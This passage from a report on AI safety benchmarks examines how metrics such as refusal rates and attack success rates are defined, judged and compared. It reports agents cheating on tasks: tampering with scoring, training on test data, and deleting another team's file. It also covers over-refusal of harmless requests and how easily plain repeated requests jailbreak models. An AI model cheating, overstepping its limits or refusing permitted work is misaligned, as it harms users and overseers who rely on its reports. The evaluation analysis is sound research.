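| Safety score, MedSafetyBench | Safety of answers to medical requests | Not stated | Medically weighted composite |
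| Detection recall, EVMbench | Flaws in expert reports that the model also finds | A language model that compares meaning | Share of known flaws |
| Detection recall, some other benchmarks | Items that the benchmark labels as positive | Exact labels or a classifier | Share of labelled items |

A high refusal rate is good in some benchmarks and bad in others. The Chinese benchmark SafetyPrompts measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, so a higher rate is better, while OR-Bench measures how often it refuses safe ones, so a lower rate is better. A model that refused everything would get the best possible result on SafetyPrompts and the worst possible on OR-Bench. T3, a test of causal judgment, has a "wise refusal rate" that rewards a model for declining to answer when the evidence is too uncertain.

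Composite scores combine several results into one, and the choice of weights can decide which model scores higher. Suppose model A scores 90 on common harms and 40 on severe ones, while model B scores 70 and 65. With equal weights, B leads by 67.5 to 65. If common harms count three times as much, A leads by 77.5 to about 69. Solanke found both equal and unequal weights in the catalogue, as well as lexicographic scoring, which compares models on the most important part first and uses the other parts only to break ties.

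Some of these shared names are more likely to mislead than others. "Accuracy" only names a formula, so few readers would assume that 90% accuracy in moderation means the same as 90% accuracy in trivia. But "safety score" names the property being measured, so readers may compare models across tests that define safety differently. Roughly in line with this, Solanke rates the risk of being misled by the name as "high" for accuracy and F1, and "very high" for safety scores, refusal rates, composites and attack success rates. These ratings are Solanke's own judgments, and the article gives no explicit rule for assigning them.

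### Several names for nearly one measurement

Solanke also found the reverse problem, in which one benchmark produces several metrics from almost the same procedure. This is a version of the jangle fallacy, Kelley's term for assuming that two things are different because they have different names.

In NESSiE, for example, test cases come in pairs. The model should withhold information in one case and provide it in the other. The Safe score counts the cases where the model correctly withholds information, the Helpful score counts the cases where it correctly provides it, and the Safe & Helpful score counts the pairs where it does both. All three scores depend on the same keyword matching, so if the keywords miss a paraphrased leak, the Safe and Safe & Helpful scores will both be too high.

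The joint score still adds information, although the three scores are not independent pieces of evidence. If a model withholds correctly in 90 of 100 pairs and helps correctly in 90, its joint score could be from 80 to 90, depending on whether its failures fall in the same pairs. A model that always refuses would score 100 for safety but 0 on the joint measure. Bertram and Geiping found that even leading models fell short of 100% and tended to favour helpfulness over safety.

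PostTrainBench, which is closer to the autonomy domain, has the same structure. It tests whether AI agents can carry out post-training, the later stage of a model's training, within a fixed computing budget. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test data or downloading a model that someone else had already tuned. The benchmark therefore checks for cheating to decide which performance results count, and the performance scores and the cheating measure come from the same runs.

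Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues warn in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that safety benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate strongly.

### Pass or fail, and how bad

Yu and colleagues found that 166 of their 210 benchmarks, or 79%, relied mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. This count appears to include mixed cases, since their coding table marks dozens of benchmarks as only partly pass-or-fail, including Cybench, a set of hacking tasks.

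A pass rate doesn't show how bad each failure is. A model that tells an offensive joke and a model that gives usable instructions for a nerve agent would each have one failure.

Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks graded harm by severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their grades, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a company's usage policy. The other 22 relied on their authors' judgment or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason.

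Without such a reason, an average grade is hard to interpret. Suppose one model gives ten harmful responses, all at grade 3 on a five-point scale, and another gives five at grade 1 and five at grade 5. Both average 3. If a grade 5 response is a hundred times as harmful as a grade 3, the second model is far more dangerous, but there is no way to tell from the scale whether that is the case. Yu and colleagues point to better-grounded scales in other fields, including the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security specialists use to rate software flaws.

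### Similar scores, different exposure

Even when two pass rates are calculated in the same way, they can imply very different numbers of failures in real use. Yu and colleagues show this by adjusting refusal rates for how often people make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

The refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, came from the AIR 2024 benchmark. The share of each category came from WildChat, a collection of about a million real user queries.

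| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Estimated failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are only about four percentage points apart, but the estimated failures differ by a factor of almost ten. Most of this gap comes from demand, because sexual requests were about 7.5 times as common. (A table in the latest version of the paper swaps the refusal rates and results for these two categories. An earlier version has them the right way round.)

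The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts. WildChat's users may also be unrepresentative, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They offer the figures to show that demand matters, not as precise estimates of risk.

A larger problem for catastrophic risks is that the formula counts failures without weighing their severity. Serious requests for help with a biological weapon are presumably very rare, so the calibrated frequency would be close to zero even if the model never refused them. Ranking risks by this frequency would put biological weapons near the bottom, even though a single success could kill a great many people.

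Yu and colleagues included severity in a second example, a trial benchmark about the mental health of American teenagers. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt that led to injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, largely because the calculation used a 59% share of use for OpenAI's platform and 3% for Anthropic's. Because the burden estimate depends on how much a product is used, it can change when the product becomes more popular, even if the model stays the same.

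### Missing definitions and missing statistics

A shared metric is of limited use if its designers have not said what it should measure. Bean and colleagues found that 21.8% of the benchmarks they reviewed did not define the phenomenon they tested, and 47.8% of the rest used a contested definition. Only about 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a stated and widely accepted definition. Alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as people intend, often targeted contested ideas such as "harmlessness".

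Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, readers can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

Yu and colleagues counted any acknowledgement of uncertainty and found one in 94% of safety benchmarks, though most were disclaimers. Bean and colleagues found a much lower percentage, but they counted only benchmarks that addressed uncertainty statistically. The two percentages measure different things, a problem the reviews also find in benchmark scores.

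### How far this applies to cyber, biology and autonomy

Solanke shows that benchmarks sometimes use the same metric name for different measurements, but not how often this happens. The article uses selected examples, and Solanke concedes that a systematic count across the whole catalogue would strengthen the case. The article therefore doesn't show that most safety metrics, or any particular share of them, are misleading.

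The reviews also include few of the tests that companies use for their capability thresholds. Many of their benchmarks concern bias, toxicity, refusals or factual errors. Yu and colleagues do include Cybench and WMDP, a question set about knowledge that could help with weapons or cyber attacks. But most of the benchmarks in these collections are fixed question sets, which are largely a different kind of test from long cyber ranges and controlled trials of uplift. Bean and colleagues included papers only up to 2024 and acknowledge that their method misses benchmarks that industry labs release without formal peer review. Alignment accounted for 8.1% of the phenomena tested in their sample.

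Published benchmarks are also a poor guide to what developers run. *SafetyPrompts*, a review of 144 open safety datasets (not the Chinese benchmark of the same name), found that evaluation practice was "highly idiosyncratic" and used only a small fraction of the available datasets.

At least one cyber risk benchmark uses the same metric name for two different abilities. EVMbench reports one pass rate for patching flaws in smart contracts and another for exploiting them. A 60% pass rate could reassure a defender if it measures patching but alarm them if it measures exploitation. Some cyber evaluations already report more than pass or fail, such as AISI's step counts for its cyber ranges.

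The closest example for autonomy is PostTrainBench, where scores depend partly on how the benchmark treats cheating. Another test of AI agents could report average performance without checking for cheating, and the two averages would not be comparable. Solanke's examples include no dedicated test of help with biological weapons. Biology benchmarks may have the same problems, but these reviews provide no direct evidence of them.

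Solanke recommends that every benchmark come with a standard record of what each metric means, who or what judges the responses, how the results are combined, and where the metric departs from its usual definition. For tests of dangerous capabilities, such a record would let outsiders see whether two pass rates are comparable, and developers would not have to adopt the same test.

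## Attack success rate

Attack success rate is the usual measure of how well a model's safeguards resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Solanke considered its name one of the most likely to mislead, although the metric looks like a good candidate for use across risk domains because testers can calculate it for chemical weapons, biological weapons or hacking.

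### What the rate estimates

In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Chouldechova and colleagues ask when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. They treat a rate as an estimate of a probability, roughly the chance that an attacker with a harmful request gets a harmful response. Three things determine this probability. The first is the success criterion, which defines which responses count as harmful. The second is the distribution of harmful requests, which is how likely the attacker is to make each request. The third is the conditions of the attack, including the model's settings, what the attacker knows, and how many tries the attacker gets.

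Two rates can be soundly compared if their estimands are comparable and each rate validly measures its own estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first requirement with a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If the 65% is survival after two years and the 40% is survival after three, the figures don't show which treatment works better, however many patients took part.

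A change in test conditions is easy to miss when the model's name stays the same. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one OpenAI model with different safeguards. An early variant, tested without the separate classifiers that screen for biological misuse, rarely refused a set of hazardous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards refused them throughout. A refusal rate reported only for "GPT-6.2 Astra" could therefore have been close to 0% or 100%, depending on the variant.

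SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so the date is also part of the test conditions. In early November, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the test's harmless biology prompts to 57%.

### Repeated tries

An attack success rate is usually the share of requests that succeed, rather than the share of tries. If a tester tries each request many times and counts it as a success when any try works, the rate will rise with the number of tries.

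The size of this effect is easy to derive. Let p be the chance that one try succeeds, and assume that tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

For a request with p = 0.01, the results are:

| Number of tries (K) | Chance of at least one success |
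|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

The safeguard is equally strong in every row. The 392 tries in the last row come from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. In it, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own jailbreak method and 0.31 for an established one, both against a version of Meta's Llama 2. With their own method, they generated 392 responses to each request and kept the one that a scoring program rated highest, but they generated only one response per request with the established method. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two figures. It would have been fairer to allow the established method 392 tries as well.

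Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment, this time with 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. The single-try success rate stayed at about 0.2 under most settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made the model's responses more random. They traced the rise to how the successes were spread across requests.

A single-try rate can't be converted into a many-try rate unless the tester also reports how often each request succeeds. In an extreme example, one model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80, while another complies with each request one time in five. Both have a single-try rate of 20%. After 49 tries at each request, the first model's rate is still 20%, while the second's is almost 100%.

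Sending the same request repeatedly can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods. On a Llama 2 model, the best method scored 0.88 with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent 160 requests from that study, unmodified, to the same model 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a new method should have to beat plain repetition before anyone calls it effective.

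### Requests and judges

Two rates with comparable estimands can still mislead if one is measured poorly, for example because of the choice of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 supposedly harmful requests used by Chu and colleagues and found that many were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's usage policy if the model had complied, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Harmless requests are a likely reason that Chu and colleagues reported single-try rates as high as 0.8 to 0.94 for some categories.

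The judge is another source of error. A judge can miss harmful responses or wrongly flag harmless ones, and the effect on a single-try rate depends on three quantities:

- α is the true attack success probability, the chance that a response really meets the success criterion.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful responses that the judge correctly counts as successes.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless responses that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

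A fraction α of the responses are harmful, and the judge counts a share TPR of them. The remaining 1 − α are harmless, and the judge counts a share FPR of those. On average, the tester will observe:

observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally safe systems can get different scores even when the judging is equally accurate for both. The table gives error rates that produce their figures.

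| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success probability (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Share of responses judged correctly | 80% | 80% |
| Observed rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System A and System B each produce 100 responses, 50 of which are harmful. On System B, the judge flags 45 of the harmful responses and 15 of the harmless ones, for a total of 60 apparent successes. On System A, it flags 38 harmful responses and 8 harmless ones, for a total of 46. The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system, but they are mostly false alarms on System B and mostly misses on System A.

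If the tester knows both error rates, the formula can be turned round to recover the true value:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.50 for both systems. The correction requires reliable labels, usually from people, for a sample of each system's responses. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method, because overall accuracy is not enough.

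Judges make different mistakes on different models. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often misclassified a characteristic safe response from Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, as harmful. In another comparison, they found that a rule-based judge gave a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order of the two models.

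The choice of judge can also change the score by far more than the gap between most models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) tested eight attack methods on three models with 50 requests. One judge counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, which gave one method 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). Another judge, a language model that scored how specific and convincing each response was, counted only 4 (2.7%). The researchers reviewed 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely restated the request.

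Which judge was stricter depended on the method, so a reader cannot adjust for strictness. A third judge, a trained classifier, gave that same method 62.7%, far above the language model's figure. For a different method, the classifier found no successes, while the language model found 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels, so in most cases they could not determine which judge was right.

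Judge error also compounds over repeated tries. If a model never complies but a judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, 100 tries per request would produce an apparent success rate of 63%, by the formula for repeated tries with p as the chance of a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each, using the default settings of a common software package. The success rate was 100% by the refusal-phrase rule and 50% by the language-model judge. Even the lower figure shows that one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

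### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes results for several risks side by side. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to developers. The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* as of 2 December 2026, and lower is better in every column.

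| Model | Chemical misuse safeguards | Biological misuse safeguards | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |

The chemical and biological columns give the chance that an attack breaks the safeguards in one attempt. The reward hacking column gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on an ordinary task.

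Gray Swan states the number of attempts, which avoids the problem in comparing 0.89 with 0.31, but its figures still can't be compared with rates from elsewhere. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) reported attack success rates of up to 88% when Cisco researchers had up to five turns of conversation with each chatbot. The highest biological figure in the table is 6.2%. This difference doesn't show that safeguards improved more than tenfold between July and December, because Cisco used a different test, different models and a different number of turns.

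The word "attempt" also needs a definition. In the Arena, where Gray Swan invites members of the public to break models, each user message counts as an attempt. The company reports 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, a success rate of 2.8% per message. The rate per participant is 26%, since 1,179 of the 4,508 participants achieved at least one break. The chemical and biological tests include attacks that run over several messages, so an attempt there is presumably sometimes longer than one in the Arena.

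A one-attempt success rate is most useful for judging casual misuse, because someone determined to build a weapon would try again. If every request were equally likely to succeed and attempts were independent, 50 attempts would raise Astra's rate on chemical misuse from 1.4% to about 51%, and Neon's from 5.7% to about 95%. If instead a few requests always succeeded and the rest never did, both rates would stay the same. The actual rates after 50 attempts are probably somewhere in between. Faisal reports that Gray Swan found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

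Other results on the same tracker allow more attempts. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, Faisal gives a success rate of 94.3% "of 15 attempts" against one Nvidia model. No whole number of successes out of 15 gives 94.3%, so the figure is probably the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. On the same simplified assumptions, that would be about 17% per attempt. Comparing 94.3% with the one-attempt figures for chemical weapons would therefore greatly overstate the difference.

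### Equal percentages for chemical and biological weapons

Neon's attack success rates for chemical and biological misuse are almost the same, at 5.7% and 6.2%, but its safeguards may be stronger in one area than the other because the two tests use different requests. If the biological test contains milder requests or better attacks, a model with weaker chemical safeguards could get the same score on both.

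Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a model a beginner's test in one risk area and a graduate-level test in another. Testers have no established way to make requests in different areas equally difficult. All three models in the table have a higher rate for biology than for chemistry. Developers may protect biology less well, or the biology test may be easier to break, and the percentages are consistent with both explanations.

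Chouldechova and colleagues consider such a comparison clearly reasonable in one case, when testers draw the requests in each area from what people really ask a deployed system. Equal rates would then mean that the system complies with equal shares of the harmful requests it receives in each area. Even then, the comparison would not show that the system is inherently more vulnerable in one area than in another. Genuine weapons requests are also presumably too rare to sample this way, so testers have to write their own.

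The two columns can still show how models differ. Astra's biological rate is about twice its chemical rate, while Neon's is only slightly higher. Both models took the same two tests, so test difficulty alone can't explain this difference. If the difference is larger than sampling error, Astra's safeguards are weaker on biology relative to chemistry than Neon's are, although Astra has the lower rate in both areas.

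Two equal rates can also cover failures that differ in how much harm they could cause. SecureBio's BioTIER test divides its 542 biology prompts into three tiers. The highest covers a narrow set of catastrophic topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. The middle tier covers potentially risky research that SecureBio would open to verified researchers, and the lowest covers biology that it thinks everyone should be able to ask about. A single rate for all three tiers would not show which tiers the failures came from.

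The same problem is worse when comparing rates across domains. Suppose a chemical test and a biological test each produce 60 successful attacks in 1,000 attempts. All 60 chemical attacks yield information already in textbooks, while three of the biological attacks yield a missing step for growing a pathogen that could spread widely. The attack success rate is 6% in both tests, but the biological failures are much more serious.

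### Cheating is a different quantity

The reward hacking column measures yet another thing, because nobody is attacking the model. Faisal describes a test of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

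The chemical and biological rates estimate how often safeguards fail when someone is trying to defeat them, while the reward hacking rate estimates how often an agent misbehaves on its own during ordinary work. Because the rates measure different things, Astra's lower score on reward hacking (0.8%) than on chemical misuse (1.4%) doesn't show that cheating is the smaller problem. Neither rate measures autonomy the way METR's time horizons do, since a very capable agent might cheat less often than a weak one.

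A person who tries to misuse a chatbot has to keep sending suspicious requests, and the provider may notice and close the account, whereas an agent gets another chance to cheat every time a customer gives it a task. If a company's tasks offered the same opportunities for cheating as the test scenarios, an agent with a rate of 0.8% would cheat about eight times in every thousand tasks, without anyone trying to make it cheat.

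Different patterns of behaviour can also produce the same average. An agent scores 4% if it always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheats in 4% of its runs in every scenario. A developer could probably fix the first pattern more easily, and a customer could avoid it by not using the agent for that kind of task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, which doesn't show whether they cheat in the same scenarios.

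The rates are quite uncertain because the number of scenarios is small. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The range across models is much wider, from 0.8% for Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the test clearly separates the best models from the worst, though it can't rank models with similar rates.

### Comparing models within one domain

Few users of these tests need to compare chemical safeguards with biological ones. A government or a customer is more likely to ask which of two models is harder to misuse in a given area, and a fixed protocol can answer that. Gray Swan has tested 54 models for chemical misuse. If the requests, attacks, number of attempts and judge are the same for every model, the estimands differ only in the model, and Astra's 1.4% against Neon's 5.7% is good evidence that Astra resists these attacks on these requests better.

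Chouldechova and colleagues' argument allows for this, but they warn that standardising the procedure does not guarantee a valid comparison, because the judge may still make more mistakes on one model than on another. This difference matters most when success rates are low. If neither model ever produced a harmful response, but the judge wrongly flagged 1% of the first model's responses and 5% of the second's, their measured success rates would be 1% and 5%. Low rates also make these errors easier to fix, since people can check every flagged response when there are only a few per hundred attempts. Finding harmful responses that the judge missed would take much more work.

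The attacks can also favour some models. Gray Swan takes the attacks in its tests from its public contests. An attack developed against one model may work less well on others, so a model can score better because nobody has yet searched for its particular weaknesses. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish success rates for attacks built against the tested model from rates for attacks transferred from another model.

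Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This protects comparisons over time, because a developer can't improve its score by training the model to refuse those exact requests. But outsiders can't check whether the requests are harmful, as Chouldechova and colleagues did with the 160 published ones. An independent reviewer with confidential access could check them without making them public.

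### Query budgets

A fixed protocol requires a decision about how many tries to allow, and that decision can change the ranking. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, propose that testers give every attack method the same budget of calls to the model under test. They count each response that the model generates as one call and define the rate for a budget of B calls as:

ASR@B = requests broken within B calls / all requests

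He and colleagues re-tested 11 attack methods with budgets of up to 100 calls. On one Llama model, a method that adapts its attacks had a success rate of 60.5% after 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for a simpler method based on random variation. After 100 calls, the simpler method was ahead, with 96.0% compared with 91.5%. Testing at only one of these budgets would have missed the reversal, so they recommend publishing the whole curve of success rates from the first call to the last.

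They also report the average number of calls used, counting a failed request as having used the full budget. This separates methods with similar success rates. On the same Llama model, two methods reached 99.0% and 96.0% within 100 calls, but the first needed 2.5 calls on average and the second 27.4. A provider that blocks accounts after ten suspicious requests would stop the second method much more often.

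He and colleagues give three reasons for counting calls instead of computing power. Every attack of this kind has to call the model, providers limit and monitor those calls, and a tester can count them even when the company keeps the model's internal details secret. But calls to the tested model don't capture all of an attacker's effort, because some methods that needed few of them made many calls to a second model that helped to write the attacks. He and colleagues therefore report calls to the second model separately.

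Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger reversal. One method led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 when the researchers limited both to five candidate responses per request. They also changed how the first method searched for a successful attack, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal.

Evaluations in different domains could share a budget more easily than they could share requests or judges. A tester can limit an attack to 20 calls whether the request concerns nerve agents, viruses or malware. The resulting rates would at least reflect the same amount of access to the model, though the same rate would not be equally serious in every domain. A budget also does not correct a biased judge. It can even hide the bias, because testing stops at the first response the judge accepts, and a larger budget gives the judge more chances to count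 a failed attack as a success.

Without a limit on attacker effort, the rate may no longer distinguish between models. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes work on universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards consistently enough to support a long harmful process. The team eventually broke every frontier model it tested, although newer safeguards made this much harder. A table of final success rates would have shown 100% for every model, with no sign of that improvement.

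This is a reason to report how much effort a jailbreak takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests four models under identical conditions and estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, while the testers did not reliably jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A dollar figure is easier to interpret than a percentage with an unstated number of tries, and it applies to all three kinds of attack. But it still depends on what counts as reliable help, and for the two models that the testers did not reliably jailbreak, it is only a lower bound, which depends on how much effort the testers put in.

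## Statistical tests for a common trait behind the scores

If the same models do well on two tests, a single trait may explain both results. Psychologists have methods for estimating how many traits are needed to explain a set of scores, and researchers have recently applied them to AI safety tests.

### How item response theory works

A percentage score counts every question equally. Item response theory instead uses the pattern of passes and failures to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its two-parameter version, the chance that a model passes a question is:

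P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the model's ability.
- b is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing.
- a is the question's discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability.

The table applies the formula to two questions that both have a difficulty of 1.

| Model's ability (θ) | Chance of passing if a = 2 | Chance of passing if a = 0.5 |
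|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% |

Passing the first question is fairly good evidence that a model's ability is above 1, while passing the second is weak evidence. Even the first question can't separate models with abilities of 5 and 6, because both would almost always pass it. A test made up of such questions would be saturated for these models.

The "ability" θ can be a tendency rather than a skill. For example, on a test of harmful requests, a refusal counts as a pass, so θ measures how readily a model refuses.

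Item response theory can put models on the same scale even if they answered different questions. It can also shorten tests by letting testers pick the questions that reveal most about a particular model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions chosen this way estimated full scores on three refusal benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions. That would cut the cost of running those benchmarks by 97% to 99%. A short version still has any faults of the full test, including a poor definition of what it measures.

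The formula assumes that one ability explains all the answers. Researchers can check this by adding more abilities and seeing whether the predictions improve.

### Eight safety benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with more than 5,000 questions in total. They first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores to look for a few latent factors that could produce the observed correlations between benchmarks.

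One factor explained 47% of the variation in these abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors after the benchmarks that grouped together.

| Factor | Benchmarks | What they test | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language models |
| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model |
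| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Giving truthful answers | Text-similarity program |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase matching |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Handling health requests whose harm depends on context | Phrase matching |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are nearly redundant, with a correlation of 0.89 between the abilities they measure. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

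An average can hide this trade-off, as these invented scores show. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | First test of harmful requests | Second test of harmful requests | Test of harmless requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 95 | 20 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B, after training to refuse more | 85 | 85 | 45 | 72 |

Models A and B have the same average, but A refuses most harmless requests and B answers many more harmful ones. Training B to refuse more raises its score by 15 points on each of the two harmful-request tests and lowers it by 25 points on the harmless-request test. Its average rises because the two harmful-request tests measure nearly the same thing, so refusal counts twice.

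In the real data, reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that refusing harmless requests raises it, increased the mean correlation between HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from −0.18 to 0.78. But averaging the three scores after this reversal would measure strictness rather than safety, and a model that refused everything would get the top score. Reporting refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately avoids both problems.

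The number of factors is less certain than the case against a single score. Some statistical criteria favoured three factors and others two, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues firmly conclude only that there are at least two. They also caution that the factor names only summarise which benchmarks grouped together.

The factor names may describe the wrong cause, because some of the apparent differences between traits could be differences between judges. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, yet these five are spread across all three factors. The factors match the judges more closely. Every benchmark in the refusal factor uses a language model as its judge, both benchmarks in the contextual harm factor use phrase matching, and the remaining two use other kinds of automated scorer. Each benchmark kept its own judge in this study, so the data can't separate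 the effect of the judge from that of the trait. Rescoring all the answers with one judge would help.

### Several traits within one benchmark

A single benchmark can also combine several traits. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that combines several safety benchmarks into one score. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%, which left only HarmBench to analyse.

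The researchers fitted several statistical models to 80% of the answers that 81 AI models gave on HarmBench, and used each to predict the remaining 20%. The best single-trait model had a prediction error of 0.322. Using separate traits for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.258. Using seven traits, one for each type of harm, reduced it to 0.255.

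Copyright questions account for much of the separation between the two traits. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised that text, not only on its willingness to refuse. But after they removed the copyright questions, two traits still predicted better than one, with an error of 0.278 against 0.293.

The seven types of harm included cybercrime and chemical or biological harm. Leaving out copyright, correlations between the types were often between about 0.65 and 0.85, which means that two types typically share about 42% to 72% of their variation. A model that is strict about one type of harm is therefore usually strict about others, but a refusal score for cybercrime can't simply replace one for chemical or biological harm.

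A combined score can also create misleading differences between developers. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal ability and found 13 requests that the two companies' models still passed at different rates. When they matched the models separately for direct, embedded and copyright requests, only one remained. One explanation is that two models can reach the same total in different ways, for example if one is strict about copyright and the other is strict about everything else. With only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, the study could have missed real differences between the companies.

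### A single scale for general capability

Capability tests have a better claim to a common trait than refusal tests do. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts models on one scale even if they have never taken the same benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of questions:

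score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability.

Suppose two benchmarks both have an α of 2. An old model scored 50% on the easy benchmark and never took the hard one, while a new model scored 50% on the hard benchmark and never took the easy one. A third model took both and scored 88% and 12%. According to the formula, the third model's capability is one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard benchmark's. The hard benchmark is therefore two units harder, and the new model is two units more capable than the old one.

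Ho and colleagues linked 179 models and 38 benchmarks in this way, using 1,324 scores, which covered only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. This could help safety testers continue a trend line when they replace a saturated test, as long as enough models have scores on both the old test and the new one.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true, but they chose the simplest version to see how well it would work. It predicts scores fairly well, explaining on average 71% of the variation within benchmarks that have more than 25 scores. However, two models with the same index value can have different strengths. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended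 to show the opposite pattern.

The exact choice of benchmarks seems to matter little for the overall ranking. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95, across 118 model versions, between the index and a capability measure built from a different set of benchmarks.

### Do cyber, biology and autonomy scores follow general capability?

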